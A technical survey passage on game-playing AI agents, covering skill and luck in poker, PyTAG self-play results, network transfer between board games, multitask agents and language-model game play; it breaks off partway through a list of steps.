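Records of online poker suggest that the size of the starting stack strongly affects how often the better player wins. In *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of Poker*, Lambrecht (2020) compared two-player tournaments with starting stacks of 1,500 chips (75 big blinds) and 500 chips (25 big blinds). A player from the top 1% would beat one from the bottom 1% in 66.9% of the 1,500-chip tournaments but only 54.4% of the 500-chip ones. The 500-chip tournaments also had stricter time limits, so stack size may not explain the whole difference.

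A third possible cause is the method of estimation. Goodman and colleagues replayed each seed 1,000 times. Cloud and Laber used hands that people had played only once, so they had to train a neural network to predict the average profit. If the network missed some of the patterns, the cards would look less important than they were.

Cloud and Laber also caution that their measure does not capture everything a player would call luck. If someone plays rock-paper-scissors at random against a machine that also chooses at random, the machine's choice explains none of the variance, because each choice wins, loses and draws equally often, yet the player would reasonably call the whole game luck. The poker result therefore means that the cards alone seldom favour one player by much, relative to how widely profits vary.

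An experiment in TAG could separate these explanations. It would replay the same seeds with stacks of 50 and 2,000 chips, and record both the winner and the profit from the first hand.

### Measuring skill

A small effect of luck doesn't imply a large effect of skill. *Ludometrics* (2018) argues that luck and skill are not opposite ends of one scale, since Tic-Tac-Toe has little of either and poker has a lot of both.

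One way to measure the skill in a game is by the spread of its players' Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2017) used this measure in *Measuring Skill and Chance in Games*. They had to replace about three-quarters of the results in a large chess database with coin flips before the spread matched that of poker.

The answer also depends on the number of hands played. Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance?*, used simulations based on online games and found that skill outweighs chance over 1,500 hands or more. They count skill as outweighing chance when a player from the top 1% has more than a 75% chance of finishing ahead of one from the bottom 1%.

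Such measures also depend on who is playing. If all the agents in a test are about equally good, their ratings will be close together and even chess will seem to be mostly luck. *Average Controllability Measures for Solitaire Games* (Faella, 2016) avoids this by using only the rules to calculate how much control a player has, averaged over every possible strategy. This method can assess a game nobody has played yet, but the average includes strategies no sensible player would use, and it works only for single-player games.

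We can learn little directly about the effect of skill from the TAG experiments, because the players were always equal. Goodman and colleagues leave unequal players for future work, which could use mirrored games, where two agents play the same seed from both seats. Suppose a 250-millisecond agent plays a 10-millisecond agent many times on one seed, winning 90% of games from the first seat and 30% from the second. Its average is 60%, which is 10 percentage points above an even 50%, so its greater skill is worth 10 points on that seed. Its win rate is 30 points above its average from the first seat and 30 points below it from the second, so the seat is worth 30 points either way. Repeating this over 200 seeds would show how much skill and seat each contribute in every game.

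## How well have agents trained on each game played?

Nearly all the PyTAG results come from two experiments by the group that built it. In the 2023 experiment, each agent trained against one fixed opponent, and in the 2024 experiment, the agents trained against earlier copies of themselves.

### Training against a fixed opponent

In the first experiment, Balla and colleagues trained PPO agents on five games. Each agent faced either a random player or a one-step look-ahead (OSLA) player, with three copies of that opponent in a four-player game. The reward depended only on the result, with a draw worth 0. The researchers ran every combination four times, with a million decisions in each run. The table shows win rates over the last 100 games of training.

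| Game | 2 players: random | 2 players: OSLA | 4 players: random | 4 players: OSLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 96% | 100% | – | – |
| Diamant | 82% | 85% | 86% | 75% |
| Love Letter | 93% | 52% | 59% | 21% |
| Exploding Kittens | 74% | 77% | 35% | 22% |
| Stratego | 26% | 2% | – | – |

An even share of wins is 25% with four players, so the fall in Exploding Kittens from 74% to 35% against random players is less dramatic than it looks. The first figure is about 1.5 times an even share and the second 1.4 times. A fairer comparison treats the agent as $s$ times as strong as each opponent and assumes that players win in proportion to their strength. If $p_2$ is the agent's win rate with two players, its expected rate with four is

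$$p_4 = \frac{s}{s+3}, \qquad s = \frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

The formula predicts win rates of 49% against random players and 53% against OSLA. The agents actually won 35% and 22%, so they played worse with more opponents, and against OSLA they won no more than an even share of games. In Diamant, the agent played better with more opponents, winning 86% of games against random players when the formula predicts 60%.

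Balla and colleagues attribute the drop in Exploding Kittens to the difficulty of learning among several players. Lack of practice is an unlikely cause, because the same training budget allowed roughly 47,000 four-player games but only 31,000 two-player games. The agent made about 21 decisions in each four-player game and 33 in each two-player game.

The researchers also trained a version with an LSTM, a type of network that carries information from one decision to the next, but this memory didn't improve play in any of the games. They suggest that the agents may need better training to use memory, or that the current observation was already enough to beat such weak opponents. The second explanation doesn't fit Love Letter very well, because the agent won only half its games against OSLA.

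In Tic-Tac-Toe, the agent beat OSLA in exactly three moves every time, the fewest possible. OSLA considers only its own next move, so it doesn't check whether its opponent is about to complete a line. Because it won so quickly, the agent had little need to learn to block, which is probably why policies like this one failed against Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS).

In Stratego, most games reached TAG's limit of 400 moves per player and counted as draws. Judging by the win rates and average rewards, about 72% of games against the random player were draws, as were about 95% of those against OSLA. A million decisions covered only about 2,600 games against OSLA, compared with more than 300,000 games of Tic-Tac-Toe. If the 2% win rate held throughout the run, the agent won about 50 games.

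### Training by self-play

For the 2024 experiment, Balla and colleagues added Sushi Go! and Dots and Boxes and switched to self-play, with three runs per game. They added a copy of the agent to the pool of ten opponents every 100,000 steps, so in a million steps the pool held practically every copy they saved. The agent got a new opponent from the pool every 20,000 steps. It first faced the random player, OSLA and MCTS in the tests.

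Each win rate below comes from 100 games in the later part of training, so the standard error can be up to 5 percentage points. The figures in brackets are for agents whose reward was their game score instead of a reward for winning.

| Game | Players | Against random | Against OSLA | Against MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 2 | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Diamant | 2 | 72% (56%) | 99% (99%) | 26% (13%) |
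| Love Letter | 2 | 80% (75%) | 22% (22%) | 17% (16%) |
| Exploding Kittens | 2 | 51% | 49% | 31% |
| Stratego | 2 | 91% | 95% | 88% |
| Dots and Boxes | 2 | 23% (100%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Sushi Go! | 2 | 53% (81%) | 64% (88%) | 0% (1%) |
| Diamant | 4 | 50% (33%) | 98% (99%) | 13% (7%) |
| Love Letter | 4 | 28% (42%) | 3% (9%) | 1% (3%) |
| Sushi Go! | 4 | 27% (76%) | 31% (88%) | 13% (5%) |

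In Exploding Kittens, the agent won 51% of its games against random players, so it was no better than a player choosing at random. Its 31% win rate against MCTS, which didn't visibly improve during training, is therefore no sign of skill. A random player would probably win about as often against MCTS, because the game involves so much luck. When trained with the reward for winning, the agents also did little better than an even share against random players in Sushi Go! and four-player Love Letter.

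Although the agent won only 5% of its Tic-Tac-Toe games against MCTS, this is a good result because it drew about 90%. Around the middle of training, it played a risky style, winning about 20% of its games but losing most of the rest. If a draw counts as half a win, its score rose from not much more than 20% to about 50% while its win rate fell.

In some games, self-play agents did worse against OSLA than the 2023 agents that had trained against it. They won 22% of their games in Love Letter, compared with 52% for the 2023 agents, and 49% in Exploding Kittens, compared with 77%. Balla and colleagues call this comparison unfair because the earlier agents only had to beat the opponent they practised against. We expect self-play agents to do better against unfamiliar opponents, but Tic-Tac-Toe is the only game for which the paper reports how the earlier agents did against a new opponent.

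### Why did Stratego change so much?

Stratego went from the worst result in 2023 to the best in 2024. Balla and colleagues suggest that the search programs play Stratego badly because the games are long, much of the state is hidden and there are thousands of possible actions. This may explain how the new agent could win 88% of its games against MCTS, but it doesn't explain the improvement since 2023, because OSLA was an opponent in both experiments and the agent's win rate against it rose from 2% to 95%.

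The improvement must have come from the training. OSLA was good at avoiding defeat, so an agent that trained against it rarely won, while self-play between two evenly matched learners may have produced more decisive games. The researchers also tuned the learning rate in 2024, after using the default settings in 2023. They didn't test the two changes separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to self-play.

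The 88% is also weak evidence of how well the agent plays by human standards. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful human player in the game's history. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Ataraxos also learned by self-play, but it has three networks, which arrange its 40 pieces, choose moves and predict the identity of the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it generates several possible sets of hidden pieces and plays out its options against each. Training cost a few thousand dollars, which is cheap for a program of this strength but far more than the cost of the few hours on a laptop that a PyTAG agent needs.

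### Missing information

In Dots and Boxes, the agent won 23% of its games against the random player when it was rewarded for winning, and 100% when its reward was its score. In both cases, its input was a list of edges that didn't show which ones surround the same box, so this missing information can't fully explain its losses. The agent must have learned a good deal about which edges belong together, at least when completing a box earned an immediate reward.

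The researchers attribute the 23% win rate to the encoding, the number of actions and the rarity of rewards. But an agent that had learned nothing should win about half its games against a random player, so self-play seems to have taught this one habits that made it worse.

In Sushi Go!, the agent lacked information about earlier turns. Each player picks a card from their hand, then passes the rest on. In a two-player game, a player who remembers the hand they just passed knows the opponent's whole hand from the second turn. The agent saw only its current hand and the cards on the table. MCTS had access to the cards revealed on earlier turns, and it won almost every game. Balla and colleagues think this access may explain the result, but they didn't train a Sushi Go! agent with memory to test this.

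A study of Gin Rummy suggests that supplying the missing information might not be enough. In this card game, two players collect sets and runs, and either can end the hand early by "knocking" once few of their cards are unmatched. In *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026) measured agents by their win rate against a rule-based expert that the agents never trained against. Adding an LSTM raised the win rate from 19.2% to 24.3%. But a PPO agent that could see its opponent's hidden cards throughout training and testing won 24.7% of its games, compared with 25.5% for agents that couldn't see them.

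Seeing the hidden cards helped a player that could use the information. A search program that could see them won 85% of its games against the expert, while one that had to guess them won 26%. The trained agent could also see them but didn't learn to use them. Sushi Go! agents might likewise fail to use a record of past hands if they received one.

Kelidari and colleagues compared several types of network, including one designed for unordered sets of cards, and found that none was clearly best. Compressing the observation into a shorter list of numbers made play worse, probably because it discarded information about exactly which cards were where.

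### Rewarding points instead of wins

Balla and colleagues tested the effect of rewarding the score in four games. It helped a lot in Sushi Go! and Dots and Boxes, made no real difference in two-player Love Letter and hurt performance in Diamant. These results are more mixed than their statement that rewarding the score improves performance in most games that have one. The improvements were also almost entirely against weak opponents. Against MCTS, rewarding the score never raised a win rate by more than two percentage points, and it halved the win rate in Diamant.

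In Diamant, maximising the expected score can conflict with maximising the chance of winning. Suppose an agent in the last cave is 10 gems behind. It can return to camp with 5 gems, or stay for a 20% chance of leaving with 12 and an 80% chance of leaving with none. Staying yields only 2.4 gems on average, so an agent that maximises its expected score returns to camp and is certain to lose, while one that maximises its chance of winning stays.

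PyTAG offers two other rewards that might avoid this problem, one based on the gap between the player and the leader and one on the player's rank. The 2024 results don't include either.

More frequent rewards aren't always better. Kelidari and colleagues rewarded an agent for each Gin Rummy move according to how well it agreed with an evaluator over the next few moves. When the evaluator looked two moves ahead, the agent never learned to play. When it looked five moves ahead, the agent stopped improving early on and collected quick rewards instead of trying to win.

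### How much can three opponents tell us?

All the 2024 win rates depend on the three opponents, none of which is an expert player. The researchers used TAG's standard version of MCTS without tuning it for any game, and they recommend stronger opponents for future work.

The Gin Rummy results show that high win rates against such opponents can be misleading. The best agents beat a random player in more than 99% of games and won 69% against information-set MCTS with 60 simulations per move. Yet the strongest won only 34% against the expert, which follows a few fixed rules and doesn't infer its opponent's cards. Even this figure is slightly inflated, because Kelidari and colleagues used games against the expert to choose which saved version of the agent to keep.

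For two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, researchers have a stricter test of generalisation to new opponents. *Exploitability* is the average result that the worst possible opponent could achieve, playing half the time from each seat. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as

$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}$$

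where $J$ is the first player's expected result and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the agent's policies in the two seats. Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors wins every game against an opponent who always plays scissors, but has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible value, because another opponent could always play paper. A player who chooses at random has an exploitability of 0.

The calculation requires finding the best reply to the agent's policy, so it is practical only for fairly small games. Rudolph and colleagues made it work for five games, including Liar's Dice and a form of Tic-Tac-Toe in which players can't see each other's marks. Across more than 7,000 training runs, methods designed for games with hidden information did no better than PPO and two similar general-purpose methods.

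The choice of PPO therefore probably didn't hold the PyTAG agents back, but the settings may have. Rudolph and colleagues point out that games with hidden information may need a stronger reward for unpredictable play than researchers normally use in single-player problems. Balla and colleagues chose their settings using Tic-Tac-Toe and Diamant, neither of which has hidden hands.

Results from the card game Big 2 are more encouraging about self-play. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, the PPO agent trained only against itself but improved against all three rule-based test opponents.

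### Would longer training help?

Balla and colleagues also tried extending training to 2.5 million steps and saw no significant change in most games, but that is still a short training run.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) shows that a simple method can produce a very strong player with more training than the PyTAG agents had. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. The agent trained by self-play for seven days on four graphics processors, with a reward only for winning or losing. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The simulator can produce more than 40 million frames a second, so it could generate as many steps as a PyTAG agent's entire training in a fraction of a second, not counting the time the network needs to choose moves and learn.

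*Ludax* (Todd, Padula and colleagues, 2025) brings this kind of speed to a whole class of board games. It turns a short description of a game's rules into a program that runs thousands of games at once on a graphics processor. To show that agents could learn in it, the researchers trained them with a method modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, which combines self-play with search. A run on Reversi took about three hours and 57 million frames. The agents did about as well as those trained on an existing hand-written version of the game, so the general description language didn't harm learning.

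Agents also improved steadily at Hex and Connect Four, but the researchers rated them only against their own earlier versions, which doesn't show how good they are. Ludax covers only two-player board games with no hidden information, so it leaves out most of what makes modern tabletop games difficult.

### Results from other modern games

*RainbowArena* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to PyTAG in its choice of games, most of which allow more than two players. It compares a language model, a random player, and reinforcement learning agents trained with and without self-play. The table shows their ratings (higher is better).

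| Game | Self-play | Learning without self-play | Language model | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splendor | 17.3 | 10.7 | −3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ticket to Ride | 17.8 | 4.6 | 9.9 | −3.4 |
| Lama | 23.7 | 15.1 | 11.9 | −1.6 |
| Gongzhu | 23.2 | 20.8 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| Papayoo | 22.7 | 18.3 | 15.0 | 9.5 |
| Wizard | 28.2 | 11.3 | 20.0 | −2.0 |

Agents trained by self-play ranked first in all six games, which supports the PyTAG group's decision to adopt it. But the ratings compare only these four types of agent, with no search program or human player among them. The three-page paper also doesn't give the length of training, the number of test games or the name of the language model.

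The PyTAG group seems to have moved on to other methods. Its project page, *Tabletop Games Framework (TAG)*, lists no PyTAG training study after 2024. In *From Code to Play* (2024), language models wrote code for players of 12 TAG games, but not complete policies. In 2026, Nguyen and Perez-Liebana trained value functions that guide a search program.

The best evidence that one learning method can master very different tabletop games comes from Sokota and colleagues. Besides Stratego, they applied their method to a smaller version of Stratego, to the Chinese card game DouDizhu and to Hanabi, a modern cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. It beat leading human players at the smaller Stratego and outperformed the best existing programs at the other two. TAG includes Hanabi, which Balla and colleagues named as a good next step for PyTAG. However, Sokota and colleagues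 trained a separate program for each game, so nothing learned in one game carried over to another.

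## Can one network learn several games and carry its skill to a new one?

Training on one game can make a network better or worse at another. Researchers speak of *positive transfer* when the earlier training helps, and *negative transfer* when the network ends up worse than one that started from scratch. Let $P_B(n)$ be how well a network plays game B after $n$ hours of training on B alone, and $P_{A \to B}(m, n)$ how well it plays B after $m$ hours on game A and then $n$ hours on B. The gain from transfer is

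$$\Delta = P_{A \to B}(m, n) - P_B(n)$$

This comparison favours transfer, because one network trains for $m + n$ hours and the other for only $n$. It shows whether a network we already have is worth reusing. To find out whether $m$ hours on A help more than $m$ extra hours on B, we would have to train both networks for $m + n$ hours.

Whether a network learns several games or carries its skill to a new one, the same weights have to fit every game. The PyTAG networks don't meet this condition because each has its own number of inputs and outputs. Networks for board games on a grid come much closer.

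### Moving a network between board games

In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) moved trained networks between games in Ludii. The networks learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. Each estimates who is winning and gives every move a probability, and a tree search uses both to choose a move.

Ludii represents a position as a stack of grids, called channels, each covering the whole board. One channel has a 1 wherever the first player has a piece, and another marks where the last move ended. The possible moves also form a stack of grids, so each move corresponds to one cell in one channel.

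Convolutional layers, which process each cell together with its neighbours, use the same weights everywhere on the board. AlphaZero's network follows these layers with others that need a fixed number of cells. The Ludii networks are *fully convolutional*, which means they use convolutions all the way to the move probabilities. To estimate who is winning, they use *global pooling*, which reduces each grid, whatever its size, to a single number such as its average. A Hex network therefore has 222,464 parameters on both a 7-by-7 and a 19-by-19 board.

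If only the board size changes, the network can play at once. If the channels differ too, the method has four steps:

1. Match the input channels by meaning. Most have a fixed meaning in every game. Channels for pieces match if the pieces have the same name, or otherwise if Ludii describes their rules in similar terms.
2. Copy the first layer's weights for every matched channel. Discard the weights for channels that the new game lacks. Channels that exist only in the new game start with random weights, or with zeros if the network won't train any further.
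3. Copy the middle layers unchanged.
4. Match the output channels and copy the last layer's weights in the same way.

For example, players in Squava place pieces on a 5-by-5 board, and four in a row wins but three in a row loses. In Dai Hasami Shogi, players move and capture pieces on a 9-by-9 board, and five in a row wins. The table shows the mapping between the two games, with the number of channels in brackets.

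| Squava | Dai Hasami Shogi | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input: cells on the board (1) | Same (1) | Copied |
| Input: each player's pieces (2) | Same (2) | Copied |
| Input: whose turn it is (2) | Same (2) | Copied |
| Input: start and end of the last two moves (4) | Same (4) | Copied |
| Input: whether the players have swapped sides (1) | None | Discarded |
| Output: pass (1) and swap sides (1) | Same (2) | Copied |
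| Output: place a piece (1) | Move a piece (49) | Copied 49 times |

The first layer of the Squava network turns 10 channels into 20, which takes 20 × 10 × 9 = 1,800 weights. The mapping copies 1,620 of them and discards the 180 for the channel that represents swapping sides. The 49 outputs for moving a piece each represent a combination of one of seven horizontal distances and one of seven vertical distances. Because these outputs all start with the same weights, the network at first gives all 49 kinds of move at a cell the same score.

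Without further training, the Squava network won none of its games of Dai Hasami Shogi. After 20 hours of training on the new game, it won 51% of games against a network trained only on Dai Hasami Shogi, so training on Squava had neither helped nor hurt. Even less carries over from Dai Hasami Shogi to Squava, because the only movement channel with a match in Squava is the one for moves that start and end in the same cell, which hardly any game uses.

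### When did the transfer help?

Every network trained for 20 hours on eight graphics processors. Soemers and colleagues then had each transferred network play 300 games against one that had trained for 20 hours on the new game. Both sides searched 800 continuations before each move. The table shows some of the transferred networks' win rates before and after another 20 hours of training on the new game.

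| Trained on | Tested on | No further training | 20 more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 9×9 | Hex, 13×13 | 100% | 100% |
| Hex, 19×19 | Hex, 13×13 | 0% | 82% |
| Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 11×11, goal reversed | 0% | 98% |
| Hex, 19×19 | Hex, 11×11, goal reversed | 0% | 3% |
| Gomoku, 9×9 | Connect6, 19×19 | 37% | 95% |
| Minishogi | Shogi | 97% | 87% |
| Shogi | Minishogi | 0% | 36% |
| Diagonal Hex, 9×9 | Hex, 13×13 | 0% | 100% |
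| Diagonal Hex, 13×13 | Hex, 13×13 | 0% | 0% |

Networks trained on small boards sometimes beat networks trained directly on the large one. Games on a large board last longer and every calculation takes more time, so a network gets through less training in 20 hours. The 100% for Hex therefore means that a network learns faster on a small board. It doesn't show which network would be better after a much longer run. Training on a small board didn't always help. A network trained on 6-by-6 Breakthrough lost every game on the 8-by-8 board.

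The 97% at Shogi is less impressive than it looks, because the opponent had probably learned very little about Shogi in its 20 hours of training. A network trained only on Hasami Shogi, a much simpler game with one type of piece, scored 53% against the same opponent. Some success was also to be expected after training on Minishogi, which is a reduced version of Shogi on a 5-by-5 board.

Most transfers between distinct games gave win rates close to 0% without further training, but a network that failed at first could still have learned something useful for the new game. The 11-by-11 Hex network lost every game when the goal was reversed, much like the stone-taking agent described earlier. After 20 hours of practice, however, it won 98% of games against a network that had only played the reversed version. Presumably it could already recognise a connection across the board and only had to learn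 that completing one now meant losing.

Diagonal Hex, in which only diagonal connections count, was the worst source of negative transfer. Soemers and colleagues tried 30 combinations of a Diagonal Hex board and a Hex board. After the extra 20 hours of training, the transferred network won less than 30% of its games in 12 combinations, between 40% and 60% in 13, and more than 70% in five. To explain the poor results, they suggest that the two rules for connecting may be too different, or that the networks had learned to expect draws, which are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex. They also suspected that a bad starting policy would generate bad practice games, but resetting the final layers before the extra training hardly changed the results.

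The gains after further training are hard to interpret. The transferred networks had trained for 40 hours in total, compared with 20 for their opponents, and some were also larger because each kept the layer widths from its original game. Squava's network won 94% of its games at Connect6 at its original width, but 41% after the researchers cut it to its opponent's width and repeated the training. Yavalath's network, which is the same size as Squava's, rose from 43% to 70% after the same change. These swings suggest that luck in a single training run matters a lot, and the paper appears to rely on one run for each pair.

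Knowing in advance which games are worth combining would help. In *General Board Game Concepts*, Piette, Stephenson and colleagues (2021) list 428 properties that Ludii can detect in a game, such as hexagonal cells, captures or winning by connection, and propose using them to guide transfer. Diagonal Hex suggests that these properties may not be a reliable guide, because it would share nearly all of them with Hex.

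### One network for three games

We can also train a network on several games at once instead of moving it from game to game. *AlphaViT* (Fujita, 2024) did this for Connect 4, Gomoku and Othello by replacing AlphaZero's convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of any length, made up of vectors called tokens.

AlphaViT makes one token for each cell of the board, describing the small patch around it, and adds three more:

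- The *value token* produces the estimate of who is winning.
- The *game token* identifies the game.
- The *pass token* produces a score for passing, which Othello sometimes requires.

A 9-by-9 Gomoku board therefore becomes 84 tokens. The output for each cell's token is the score for playing there, and the program masks illegal moves. For Connect 4, it uses only seven outputs, one for each column.

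The joint network was trained on self-play from all three games, using one batch of positions from each game in turn. The table shows Elo ratings after 1,000 rounds of training.

| Game | AlphaViT, three games | AlphaViT, one game | AlphaZero, one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect 4 | 1950 | 1846 | 2114 |
| Gomoku, 9×9 | 2024 | 1966 | 2038 |
| Othello, 8×8 | 1910 | 2017 | 1996 |

A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of about 64%. Joint training helped in Connect 4 and hurt in Othello, while the difference in Gomoku was within the margin of error. Fujita also trained deeper networks for up to 3,000 rounds. Late in those runs, the joint network was 143 points ahead in Gomoku, 59 behind in Othello and about level in Connect 4. Training for too long weakened only the single-game Gomoku networks, not the joint ones. Fujita suggests that learning several games may protect a network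 against overfitting.

So one set of weights can play three games with little loss of strength. It isn't clear that joint training saved any practice, though, because the joint network seems to have had as many updates on each game as a specialist, or about three times as many in total.

AlphaViT was tested on unseen board sizes but not on unseen games, and the results were mixed. On a 6-by-6 Othello board, the network trained only on 8-by-8 Othello scored 1819. The joint network scored 1090, well below a plain tree search with 100 simulations (1367). Fujita attributes the joint networks' weak results on small boards to a lack of training on them, but the single-game network hadn't trained on them either. The joint network was also weaker than the single-game network on the smaller Connect 4 board (1402 against 1517), but the two did about equally well on the smaller Gomoku board.

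A fourth game would also need a new game token. The existing tokens only label the three known games, and a label contains no information about a game's rules.

### Shared screens and controllers

Video games avoid the problem of matching channels because they can all share one screen format and one set of controls. In 2022, DeepMind's Gato used a single network for hundreds of tasks, including playing Atari games and controlling a robot arm. Google researchers also trained a "multi-game decision transformer" that year, which played more than 40 Atari games. Both learned from recordings of other players instead of by trial and error.

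Learning many games by trial and error has been harder, because an update that helps with one game can undo what the network has learned about another. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), which trains one network on 26 Atari games, notes that performance dropped severely in the multi-game version of an earlier method. It treats the performance of 26 separately trained networks as the upper bound for its single network.

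MMBench, which Hansen and colleagues introduced in 2026, is much broader. Taboga and colleagues list 200 tasks in it, from games and robotics. Hansen's agent, Newt, learns a model of how the world responds to its actions and uses it to plan. Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, matched or beat Newt in all ten domains with an agent that doesn't plan. Their agent also learns to predict the next state and reward, but only to improve its internal description of its situation. It also adapted better than Newt to tasks it hadn't trained on.

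Most of these runs lasted 10 million steps and the longest lasted 50 million, while earlier work used 100 million, so Newt might still catch up with longer training. All the tasks share one action space, so MMBench tests whether one network can learn many tasks, but not whether an agent can cope with a new kind of action.

ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) has the most general controls of these systems because it plays by moving the mouse, clicking and pressing keys. It learned from recordings of more than 500 games. With little training data for these controls, the agent did worse than one with purpose-built controls. But adding 200 billion tokens of data from other games raised its success rate in Minecraft from 42% to 65%. This is large-scale positive transfer, although the agent also had more training overall.

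Game-TARS then played four browser games that were not in its training data. In most cases, its score was close to or higher than those of people new to the games. The comparison used its best score from at least five runs, and the games paused while it computed its next action.

*Odysseus* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text, on five levels of Super Mario Land. The model's average distance from the start of a level rose from 270 to 1,512, out of a possible 2,316. To test generalisation, the researchers also started it from hand-picked points within levels. From these points, it did 32.2% better than the original model on the five training levels and 41.5% better on five others, so what it had learned also helped on levels it had not practised. On the 32 levels of a second game, Super Mario Bros.,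 it did 23.1% better.

The five other levels were not entirely new, because before the reinforcement learning the model had been trained on about 5,000 frames from all ten levels, together with a stronger model's descriptions and suggested actions. Super Mario Bros. is a better test, but it has nearly the same controls and the same aim of running to the right.

### Teachers that disagree

Yi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, try to combine experts at several games into one vision-language model that can play other games. Each training game has a teacher, a hand-written program that reads the game's internal state and outputs the right action. The student receives only the screen and a short instruction. As it plays, the teachers correct it where it makes a mistake or its confidence is low.

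The student has no fixed list of outputs. It scores each legal command as a piece of text:

$$s(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{L_a} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L_a} \log p(y_\ell \mid x, y_{<\ell})$$

Here $x$ is the screen and instruction, and $y_1$ to $y_{L_a}$ are the tokens that spell out command $a$. Dividing by the length $L_a$ stops a long command like "move_right" from scoring lower than "wait" just because it has more tokens. As with the Big 2 agent that scores descriptions of plays, new actions don't require a new output layer.

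After training on two timing games, the student reached the target score in 26 of 30 attempts at GeoDash, a jumping game it had never played. After training on three steering games, it succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts at Doodle Jump. The original model succeeded 0 times at GeoDash and 3 times at Doodle Jump. On a second task with at least double the target, every method, including the student, failed all 30 attempts in both games because the target could not be reached within the limit of 100 decisions.

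The GeoDash result looks weaker because a program that jumped at fixed intervals, without any input from the screen, reached the target 16 times out of 30. In Doodle Jump, a fixed pattern never succeeded, so the 24 successes there are better evidence of transfer.

The experiment also shows how negative transfer can arise during joint training. In one steering game the player has to land on platforms, and in another the player has to dodge blocks that look much the same, so one teacher corrects the student towards an object and the other away from it. With the two timing games, giving both teachers' corrections equal weight cut the student's successes at GeoDash from 11 to 7. Yi and colleagues therefore trained a specialist on each game, tested it on its own game and the others, and gave less weight to teachers whose specialists did badly. This raised successes from 7 to 26.

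They tested the two students on six unseen games in all, and the gains tended to be smaller in games whose actions and behaviour were less like those in training. The largest gain, in an obstacle-dodging game called Edge Surf, didn't fit this trend.

### Cards and hidden hands

We can't assume that these methods would work for the card games in TAG. The games in the Ludii transfer and AlphaViT experiments all have two players, no chance and no hidden information. Convolutions suit these games because a line of pieces means much the same thing anywhere on the board, but a hand of cards has no comparable spatial structure.

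Copying weights between PyTAG's separate networks would make little sense. Love Letter and Exploding Kittens both give the agent counters for types of card, but the third counter stands for a different card in each game, with a different effect. Soemers and colleagues could match many pieces by name because related games in Ludii tend to use the same piece names, but modern card games seldom share card names.

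Showing every game on a screen, as Game-TARS does, would solve the problem of format but not that of hidden information. The unseen games in the *Game-TARS*, *Odysseus* and distillation experiments were mainly about moving, aiming and timing, and none had an opponent with a secret hand. *Odysseus* works from the current frame alone and Yi and colleagues' student from the last one or two, so neither could keep track of which cards an opponent had played. Working out what an opponent holds could be useful in dozens of tabletop games, but these experiments don't test whether that skill transfers.

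The number of players also matters. The Ludii and AlphaViT networks estimate who is winning with a single number, which is enough when one player's gain is the other's loss. A four-player game needs an estimate for each player, and a network trained only on two-player games has never had to learn which opponent to attack.

Taboga and colleagues' work on buildings suggests one possible common format for different games. They describe each building as a graph whose nodes each have a type, such as a room or heating equipment, and nodes of the same type have the same kinds of input and action. A tabletop version could have nodes for players, cards and places on the board, which would allow hands of any size. Somebody would still have to choose features that can describe both a Guard in Love Letter and a Copper in Dominion.

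Traditional card games would be an easier place to start. TAG includes Poker, Blackjack and Hearts, which all use the standard deck, so the inputs for individual cards would match exactly even though the goals differ. Researchers could train a network on Hearts, continue its training on Poker, and compare it with one trained for the same total time on Poker alone.

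## Can language-model agents play games they have never seen?

A language model can play two games that have no cards, boards or actions in common, because both can be described to it in text. Its input is a variable-length sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). In Love Letter, the text could give the rules, state that the player holds a Guard and a Priest, and list the discarded cards and the legal moves. The model replies by writing one of those moves. Adding a card only requires adding a sentence to the text, so the same weights can attempt Love Letter, Stratego or a newly invented game. Researchers already test models on board games this way, for example in the arena of ten Eurogames mentioned earlier.

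Playing a game through text still poses several difficulties. If the legal moves aren't listed, the model has to work them out and may get them wrong, but a list is impractical when a state offers millions of moves. The model also has to keep track of the position over a long text, and it usually picks a move without a search program to check what could follow. The game may not be new to the model either, since its training data may include the rulebook and strategy advice. Luo and colleagues caution that using one pretrained model in several games doesn't by itself demonstrate transfer.

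### Writing the game as a program

A language model can also write a simulator of the game and leave the choice of moves to a search program. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, developed this method at Google DeepMind. (In *From Code to Play*, by contrast, language models wrote the player, and TAG supplied the game.) It has five steps:

1. Players that move at random complete five games, and the system records every observation, legal move, reward and state.
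2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, reads the written rules and these records, then writes a Python program. The program lists the legal moves, applies a move, gives the odds of chance events, works out what each player sees and scores the result.
3. The system turns the records into tests. Given the position before a recorded move, for example, the program must produce the position that followed.
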